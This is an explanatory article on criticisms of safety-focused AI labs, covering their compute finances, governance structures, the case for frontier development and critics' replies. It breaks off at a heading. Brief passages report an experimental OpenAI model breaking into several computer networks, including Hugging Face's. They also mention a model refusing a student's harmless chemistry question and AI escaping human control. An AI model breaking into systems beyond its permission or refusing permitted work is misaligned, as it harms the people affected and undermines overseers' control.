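# Criticisms of safety-focused AI labs and the labs' replies

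## What a safety-focused AI lab is, and who criticises it

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Frontier labs make systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini, which write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the people who run these companies believe that such systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills or permanently disempowers humanity. A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab that says it was founded partly to reduce this danger. Anthropic is the clearest case in 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind started from similar concerns, though both have since moved some way from their early promises.

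Much of the criticism starts from how odd this position looks. The labs answer that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful developers should be among the leaders. Whether they can act on that answer depends partly on who funds them and who can overrule their managers.

### Compute, investors and suppliers

A lab trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers slightly after each batch of predictions. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and further training then turns the result into a usable assistant. After release, the model also needs chips to answer each customer's question. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute".

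In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers, according to Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Revenue of $16.28 billion covered both. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites an amended stock market filing of 10 November that lists purchases and leases totalling $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company must order capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn, and risks losing customers to competitors if it orders too little or being unable to pay if it orders too much. He says it plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile.

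Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not anyone uses the chips, but many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Kahn quotes the company's own conclusion: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

OpenAI has been further from covering its costs. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In a July 2026 presentation, the company projected about $856 billion in compute and infrastructure spending for 2026 to 2030, and a net cash outflow of $278 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, explains that the outflow is so much smaller than the spending because partners finance much of the construction.

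Those partners are few. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's compute suppliers, part-owners, customers and competitors. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first and could learn about its business from its orders. Anthropic also rents capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX and has begun to arrange its own data centres to reduce its dependence. OpenAI's position is similar. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, alongside computing agreements with Amazon and Nvidia. Google DeepMind doesn't have to negotiate such deals because its parent company funds it from a very profitable business, but it has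 no independent money either.

A lab in this situation can still hold back a model it thinks is dangerous. But it will be paying for data centres while it waits, and the companies it owes may be selling a competing product.

### How three labs came to claim a safety mission

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In an online interview the following year, Legg ranked AI first among the century's risks to humanity. When Google bought the company in 2014, it promised the founders as terms of the sale that an ethics board would oversee the technology and that nobody would use it for military purposes. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure but failed to get one. In 2023 Google merged the company with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind. In 2025 Google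 dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons.

OpenAI began in 2015, partly as a response to Google's lead in AI. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, set it up as a nonprofit so that no shareholder would have a claim on the artificial general intelligence (AGI) they hoped to build. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said the organisation's primary duty was to humanity. OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project, because it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

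The promise was looser than it sounds, because OpenAI would decide which rivals counted as value-aligned and would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. The same Charter committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. That commitment was expensive, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns.

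For some years OpenAI pointed to the Charter's assistance clause and the limit on returns as reasons to trust it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the limit as a way to remove the temptation to deploy "something potentially catastrophically dangerous" for profit. Since the company's restructuring in 2025, however, shareholders have held ordinary stock with no limit on its growth. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, has no equivalent of the assistance clause. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That is probably right in practice, though OpenAI did not announce a repeal and still had the Charter on its website in June. Altman also wrote that he expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before it goes further, but this forecast does not oblige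 OpenAI to stop competing.

OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the loss of the word "safely" with the company's turn to profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traces the deletion to the 2024 version, which cut several sentences down to one. The loss of one adverb is weak evidence of how a company behaves, but the loss of the clause matters more because it described something OpenAI would have had to do.

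Anthropic grew out of a dispute inside OpenAI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), documents that Dario Amodei was discussing the risks of superintelligence with other worried people as early as 2013, before either company existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. By 2017 he was on OpenAI's two-person safety team and was saying publicly that he feared an arms race between developers. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that the labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalls, in a *New Yorker* account that Alexander cites, that Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one side's memory of the meeting, but it fits what happened next. Amodei led a faction that put safety first against Brockman's more commercial one,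 and usually lost. He left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he, his sister Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders started Anthropic.

The early dates are evidence against the simplest cynical account, that executives invented the danger once they had something to sell. They don't show whether the same people still act on what they believed in 2013, now that they have a company to run and enormous bills to pay.

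### Who controls the labs on paper

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. The directors of an ordinary American company answer mainly to its shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law, which governs both companies, does not set how much weight each interest must get, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. Directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but this legal structure does little to compel them to do so.

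Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who hold a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but carries the right to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic as outside counsel, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust's power was to grow in stages. The Trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

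In early October 2026, the Trust's appointees were one director short of that majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the Trust, but one of those four had been vacant since May. The Trust had therefore chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them was not public at the time.

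Anthropic listed its shares in November and became the most valuable public benefit corporation, as The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) had anticipated. When it listed, it also gave its founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on everything that goes to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a blogger who takes the danger of AI very seriously, adds that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Public shareholders have very little say. If commercial pressure changes how Anthropic behaves, that pressure is more likely to come from compute bills, or from founders and staff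 whose own wealth is in the shares, than from a shareholders' revolt.

OpenAI took its present form on 28 October 2025, when its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at roughly $130 billion and promised $25 billion for health research and for technical defences against AI's risks. The Foundation therefore has a great deal to spend on its mission, but most of its wealth depends on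 the value of the company it is supposed to restrain.

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation oversees safety and security across the organisation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. When the recapitalisation closed, the other seven Foundation directors also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to review the change because charitable assets were at stake, wanted more separation. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records requirements for at least two Foundation-only directors within a year and for advance notice of significant governance changes. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments* lists another condition, that the company must put public safety and security above shareholders' interests. This duty is stricter than the balancing of interests that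 the law requires of Anthropic, and officials outside the company can enforce it. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she and her Californian colleague would sue if necessary. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* is more sceptical, noting that a stock market listing, which the new structure makes easier, would increase the pressure to make money.

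Such powers have been seriously tested only once. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were off the board. The board had undisputed legal authority to dismiss him, but it lacked the support of the staff and of Microsoft, its computing supplier, and the company could not operate without them. Neither Anthropic's Trust nor OpenAI's new Foundation has yet faced a comparable test, and Google DeepMind, as part of an ordinary corporation, has no separate body of this kind.

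### Who claims the label, and who objects

By late 2026, Anthropic relies on the safety label more than any other lab, and even presents its legal form to investors as an expression of its focus on safety. OpenAI still says it must build safe systems and do serious research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), but its current principles begin with wide access and empowering users. Google DeepMind keeps safety teams and, like the other two, publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for. Meta, Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers of freely downloadable models, such as DeepSeek, do not claim that they exist to reduce catastrophic risk, even where they publish safety policies. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his part in inventing modern AI, runs a $3 billion AI company and, as Alexander notes, says he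 is not worried.

Three groups criticise the safety-focused labs. Safety advocates accept that the danger is real and accuse the labs of racing toward it and breaking promises meant to make the race tolerable. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, say, along with allied officials and rival companies, that the labs exaggerate the danger, either to advertise their products or to obtain rules that only large companies can meet. Critics concerned with present harms say that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing, such as copying other people's work and using scarce water.

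These charges cannot all be true, because the labs cannot be racing toward a danger that is mostly invented. One critic considers Anthropic's warnings hype, while Mowshowitz complains that the company played down the danger in its prospectus, the document written for potential buyers of its shares. Public officials also disagree. Some in Washington think the labs are too timid, while in 2026 a coalition of 15 states accused OpenAI of running an experimental model without adequate safeguards. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, that model broke into several computer networks, including those of another AI company, Hugging Face.

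Other pairs of criticisms sound contradictory but are compatible. For example, the complaint that a lab is too cautious is usually about what customers may do with its current model, while the complaint that it is too reckless is usually about its decision to build the next one. A lab's current model can refuse a chemistry student's harmless question while the lab trains a new model that it does not know how to control.

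## Why these labs build what they warn about

In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to train its models' character, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "peculiar" because it is developing what it believes may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They describe the decision as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Whether the bet is right depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, so neither a bad outcome for humanity nor the sincerity of everyone at the company would settle the question.

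### The argument for being at the frontier

Anthropic's statements, taken together, supply four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whether or not a particular careful developer takes part.
2. The outcome is likely to be safer if careful developers are among the leaders.
3. Research on making AI safe needs access to the strongest models.
4. Only a company at the frontier can move industry norms and governments.

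If all four hold, a careful developer should build frontier AI, provided its presence does not make the race much more dangerous. Much of the dispute is about whether it would.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work through a computer as a person does. He expects others to build it because many actors can, including authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he also considers what humanity would lose by holding back, citing his own father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

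The case for having careful labs lead AI development assumes that the size of the danger depends on how AI is built. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with set odds. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can inspect its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

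Amodei argues in the September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 and speaks for himself, lists more things that frontier companies are well placed to do, including alignment research on frontier models, public demonstrations of alarming behaviour, and a switch to large-scale automated safety research at the right time.

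Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more weight in policy and industry norms. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push others to adopt similar or better ones. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

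Many people take the phrase to mean a more aggressive strategy. David Bau's blog post *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) describes it as building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Amodei rejects this reading in the November essay, but he concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 infers from the company's conduct a strategy closer to Bau's version, in which Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses to use its lead for alignment research before going on. This plan requires a lead, whereas a company can set an example from second place. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be under a month.

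OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge for similar reasons. But Jakub Pachocki, one of its researchers, believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

The argument fits Google DeepMind less well, because there was no careless leader for its founders to displace when they started. It now gives the company's safety-minded staff a reason to stay, since the company would almost certainly go on building AI without them.

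### When entering the race lowers the risk

Some illustrative numbers make the proviso easier to examine. They are not estimates. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless lab leads and 15% if a careful one does, and that a careless lab will certainly lead unless the careful one enters. Entry gives the careful lab a chance *q* of leading. It also makes everyone hurry, which adds an amount *a* to the risk whoever leads. The total risk with entry is then

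0.15*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*) + *a* = 0.30 − 0.15*q* + *a*

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% without a safety-focused lab, and the lab's work would cut that by 15%, or 4.5 percentage points. Its entry then reduces the overall risk only if the extra competition it creates adds less than 4.5 points. If competition adds 2 points, the total falls to 27.5%, but if it adds 6, the total rises to 31.5%.

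This simple version gives the careful lab no credit for influencing its rivals. To include the race to the top, suppose that the lab's example cuts the risk by an amount *s* when a careless lab leads. Entry then helps if *a* is less than 0.15*q* + *s*(1 − *q*). The limit moves a long way as the assumptions change:

| Illustrative assumptions | Most extra risk that entry can add and still help |
|---|---|
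| Careful lab's risk 15%, *q* = 0.3, no influence on rivals | 4.5 points |
| The same, but *q* = 0.1 | 1.5 points |
| Careful lab's risk 27%, *q* = 0.3, no influence on rivals | 0.9 points |
| Careful lab's risk 15%, *q* = 0.3, influence worth 3 points | 6.6 points |
| No chance of leading, influence worth 3 points | 3 points |

The gap between 30% and 15% is the difference between the careful lab and whichever company would otherwise lead. For Anthropic, that company might well be OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which also say they are careful, so the true difference could be much smaller than 15 points. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but considers its models obviously better aligned in everyday use than OpenAI's. That is some evidence of a gap, but we can infer little from it about how either company would manage a system far more capable than any human.

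The formula also covers only one company's decision to enter. Suppose three careful labs each believe they have an even chance of leading, so each will accept up to 7.5 points of extra risk. If each adds 7 points and the additions sum, the total reaches 36% even when one of the three is certain to lead (30 − 15 + 21). Each lab's calculation looks sound, but together they increase the risk, because three labs can't all have an even chance of leading. The worry is plausible because OpenAI's founders were responding to Google's lead, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

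### Which premises the critics reject

Critics who want AI development to slow down usually attack the claim that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, denies that anything about the AI future is inevitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable, and that a race between a few unconstrained companies for market share and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, partly agrees with the labs. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) but can delay it, and they propose a delay to 2040. The labs' argument depends on the stronger claim that superintelligence will arrive soon whatever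 a careful developer does, because a delay would leave time to learn how to control it.

Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Anthropic's prospectus, focuses on how much safer a careful leader would be. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says the strategy makes sense only if good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. In the example, this is the lab whose own risk is 27%, which does harm if it adds more than a tiny amount to the race. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he allows that the company looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods. So part of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which evidence about Anthropic's character cannot resolve.

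Carlsmith is closer to Mowshowitz here than to his own chief executive, Amodei, who wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Carlsmith believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of, which he spent much of a year writing up, amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem.

Accelerationists accept that powerful AI is coming but doubt the 30% figure. If the danger is close to zero, a careful lab has almost nothing to reduce, and its claim to a special responsibility looks like a claim to power. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, issued around Anthropic's stock market listing, accuses the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Its signatories include Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research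 Institute, who fears that superintelligence will kill everyone. The two almost certainly signed for different reasons. Critics concerned with present harms object instead that the calculation covers only a possible catastrophe, not damage that is already happening.

Studying a frontier model does not require building one, which weakens the premise about research. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access to frontier companies that employees have. If current models really are an almost endless source of insight, researchers have plenty to study before anyone trains a stronger one. Amodei draws a similar conclusion, since he now wants a slower pace, but that conclusion makes research a weaker reason to keep up with the leaders.

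A company with products to sell is not always the most persuasive source of warnings about AI. One commenter on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argues that people who warn the public should be as free of financial interests as possible, because listeners struggle to tell which statements serve a company, and some assume that talk of extinction is good for business. A frontier company can answer that it has something to give up, and Amodei says that Anthropic has forgone revenue and parts of its lead. But the premise that only frontier companies can have this influence is too strong. Carlsmith's claim that they are "uniquely and/or unusually well-positioned" to do certain good things is easier to defend.

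### What else the founders could have done

The break-even example compares entering the race with doing nothing, but Anthropic's founders and staff had other options. Carlsmith, a philosopher who helps design Claude's character at Anthropic, says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company. He warns, however, that this can mislead unless one also imagines what its staff would be doing instead. Some would presumably be working for governments, universities or nonprofits. He accepts that gathering so many safety-minded people in one company risks groupthink and may make them less willing to criticise it. He replies that his own work is notably better done there, and says he is otherwise "biting the bullet". That may justify his move, but it does not show that the staff as a whole are best employed at Anthropic. The objection applies less to money, since few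 of the investors who funded Anthropic's data centres would have given the same billions to a safety institute.

The same people could instead campaign for a collective stop. Suppose, again for illustration, that a stop would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%. Entering the industry, at 2 points of added risk, leaves a total risk of 27.5%, so campaigning from outside does better if it raises the chance of a stop by more than 12.5 percentage points. Whether a campaign could achieve that is a political question, and a lab might also campaign from inside the industry.

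Amodei replies that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He distinguishes a halt from pacing, a deliberate slowing of progress, which he now wants democratic governments and the industry to arrange together. Anthropic had moved in this direction by June, when it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), which quotes the passage, points out that a pause would be convenient for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue.

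Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He then wants governments to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. An older AI Impacts essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that people in the field are enthusiastic about tackling enormous technical obstacles but treat the obstacles to slowing down as a reason not to try.

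Game theory also gives a reason not to assume that rivals will race. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, imagines two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have good reason to rush too, because winning lowers the risk and gives you a world order you prefer. If it is holding back, rushing adds 40 points of risk, and winning may not be worth that. The situation can therefore be a "stag hunt", in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, announcing that rivals will never slow down can help make it true. But Carlsmith warns that the model fails if one player doesn't believe in the danger, since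 that player will rush anyway, and several real developers fit that description.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a threatening technology on the grounds that one can do it more safely than competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that supposedly make it necessary. Carlsmith partly agrees, and thinks Anthropic should be ready to join the right kind of effort to stop everyone, including itself.

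### Whether anyone may take the bet for everyone else

Even if a company's entry lowers the total risk, that doesn't necessarily entitle the company to impose its share of the risk on others. If the bet failed, billions of people who never agreed to it and cannot opt out would die. On this view, a rival's bad intentions don't make it permissible to build such a system, much as learning of a plot against a neighbour doesn't make it permissible to carry out a gentler version. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, made the complaint in terms of gambling, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

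The best reply is that people would still be at risk if the careful lab abstained. In the example, each person faces a 30% risk if the lab stays out and 27.5% if it enters. The people who bear the risk it adds are the same people who benefit from the overall reduction, so nobody is sacrificed for somebody else. Someone who believed these estimates would have reason to agree to the lab's entry. But nobody has asked the people at risk, and the company that wants to enter both makes the estimates and profits if they favour entry.

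Carlsmith concedes most of the objection. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. In his view, medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, and the only viable justification is that someone else would build superintelligence anyway. He still doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone today, partly because some rivals intend to continue whatever anyone else does. But he thinks a time to drop out may come, and wishes he were more confident that the company would recognise it.

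If governments could reliably stop everyone, Carlsmith's justification for continuing would disappear. But Amodei also relies on the benefits of AI and on his belief that it can be safe, and those reasons would remain.

In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, and write that Anthropic takes full responsibility for its actions. But Anthropic can take responsibility without having the public's permission. Amodei addresses this more directly when he writes that society "must have a say". He has proposed letting governments block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, which Lifland also supports. Such a law would give some control to voters in the country that passed it, though people everywhere bear the risk. Anthropic has promised to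 stop if it no longer believes that AI can be safe, but without such a law, that decision is left to Anthropic.

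## Safety advocates say the labs race toward the danger they describe

Many safety advocates would not trust Anthropic with that decision, because they think its conduct already contradicts its warnings. They largely accept the warnings and ask why people who believe them are moving so fast. Some suspect that Anthropic talks about safety mainly to attract money and staff. Others think its leaders are sincere but reckless. The difference matters because a lab could prove its sincerity and still be reckless.

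### An argument from the labs' own beliefs

Soares, posting as So8res, derives the duty to change the circumstances from what the leaders of AI companies say they believe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These leaders acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity.
2. They work toward such machines anyway, on the grounds that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.
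3. This excuse is only as good as the claim that circumstances leave them no better choice.
4. Anyone who relies on it therefore has a duty to do everything in their power to change those circumstances.
5. Anthropic's leaders are not doing so.

One can accept the first four steps without sharing Soares's much darker view of the danger. A surgeon who operates without anaesthetic because the hospital has run out has a decent excuse, but the excuse is weaker if he has never asked anyone to order more.

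The fifth step is harder to establish. Few people do everything in their power about anything, so a company could fail Soares's test while trying quite hard. A fairer test is whether the company's effort is in proportion to its excuse. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei conceded that the measures Anthropic and other safety advocates had been requesting, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He explained that the right policies were difficult to design, even where the political will existed, because AI's most radical effects had not yet appeared. He thought the evidence had become undeniable only in the previous few months.

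That is a reasonable account of why a company might have asked for little in 2024, but it fits January 2026 less well. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January essay as affirming racing and ruling out doing very much, because others would go ahead regardless. By September Amodei was asking those others to slow down with him, which meant trying to change what he had treated as fixed in January.

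Amodei's defenders can say that he asked for more as soon as the politics allowed it. Soares can answer that the politics depend partly on what people like Amodei are willing to say, and the events of September give him some support. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention to the danger surged within days of Coxon's resignation on 9 September, and that calls for a slowdown from the heads of frontier companies added to it. If a resignation and a few statements could draw that much attention in a week, the same executives might have achieved something by trying earlier.

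Soares also complains about a lack of candour. In a September interview Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei instead discussed whether Coxon's concerns were mainly about Anthropic, and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Coxon almost immediately rejected Amodei's description of his concerns. One evasive answer on television proves little, but Coxon had written when he resigned that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Such softening weakens the defence that Anthropic is doing what it can to change the circumstances, because voters are unlikely to demand a slower race if the people running it make the danger sound modest.

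### Whether Anthropic has drifted

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, has made the most detailed case that Anthropic's leaders went back on their promises. He concludes that staff and recruits should treat the company much like any other frontier lab trying to win, although he thinks the other labs are worse.

Samin argues that Amodei led early investors and recruits to believe that Anthropic would train strong models for safety research but would not push the frontier, and would release a model only after a competitor had released one as good. He reports that two early investors had this impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its peers on most of the common tests. Some employees have since said that holding back was the company's strategy at the time and never a commitment. If they are right, the investors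 misunderstood, but Anthropic should have corrected such an important misunderstanding if it knew about it.

Samin's second complaint rests on a written statement rather than anyone's memory of a conversation. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary, and that it would sound the alarm if things looked bad. Samin asks what evidence would count and how it would reach decision-makers, and says he has found no public answer. The same gap weakens Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be safe, because outsiders cannot check a promise to respond to evidence if nobody has said what that evidence would be.

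He also argues that if Anthropic's leaders were changing their minds because they were learning, some of the changes would have made the company more cautious and others less. Instead, the changes have consistently made Anthropic more like an ordinary competitor, which suggests that its leaders made them because they were convenient.

This is a good reason for suspicion, but it isn't proof. Amodei says he has repeatedly learned that the race to the top works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier. That belief alone could lead someone to want larger models, more computing and looser promises to pause, though it is also what a company eager to compete would most like to believe. Some readers who share Samin's worries have objected that he does too little to separate deceit from an honest change of mind. He was also writing before the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic asked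 for a slower pace and put off a training run, neither of which fits the pattern he describes.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a much broader group took up the charge. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a text of three sentences. Its purpose, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), was to challenge the gap between the company's safety branding and its behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, lists the organisers' three accusations:

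- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the work of building better AI systems, while it presents the same thing to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Six days later there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The sale still raised over $81 billion.

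Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US and wants AI development to stop, signed the same text as the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. The signatories write that Anthropic warns of an AI escaping human control, which they can accept whether or not they share the fear. They call on people to reject the company's attempt to gain power, but they don't ask for a pause, a particular law or a particular speed of development. So a pause campaigner can sign because Anthropic is racing, and an accelerationist because it claims to be the one company fit to lead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Constantin that the signatories agree on very little, but all see a danger in a company that mistakes its own supremacy for the common good.

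The list's length and variety show how many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but they are much weaker evidence for any one accusation. A signatory who cares about state AI laws may have no opinion on recursive self-improvement. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes freely downloadable models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI, runs another AI company.

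The accusation about power is the hardest to test, because it concerns what Anthropic would do with a lead. CA23 argues that after pausing for alignment research, Anthropic would complete an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very fast, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI. Anthropic's conduct alone cannot show whether it has this plan. A company with such a plan would need to be first, but a company competing hard for ordinary commercial reasons would behave in much the same way. Amodei describes the strategy as setting an example.

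### Calvin's list and Amodei's

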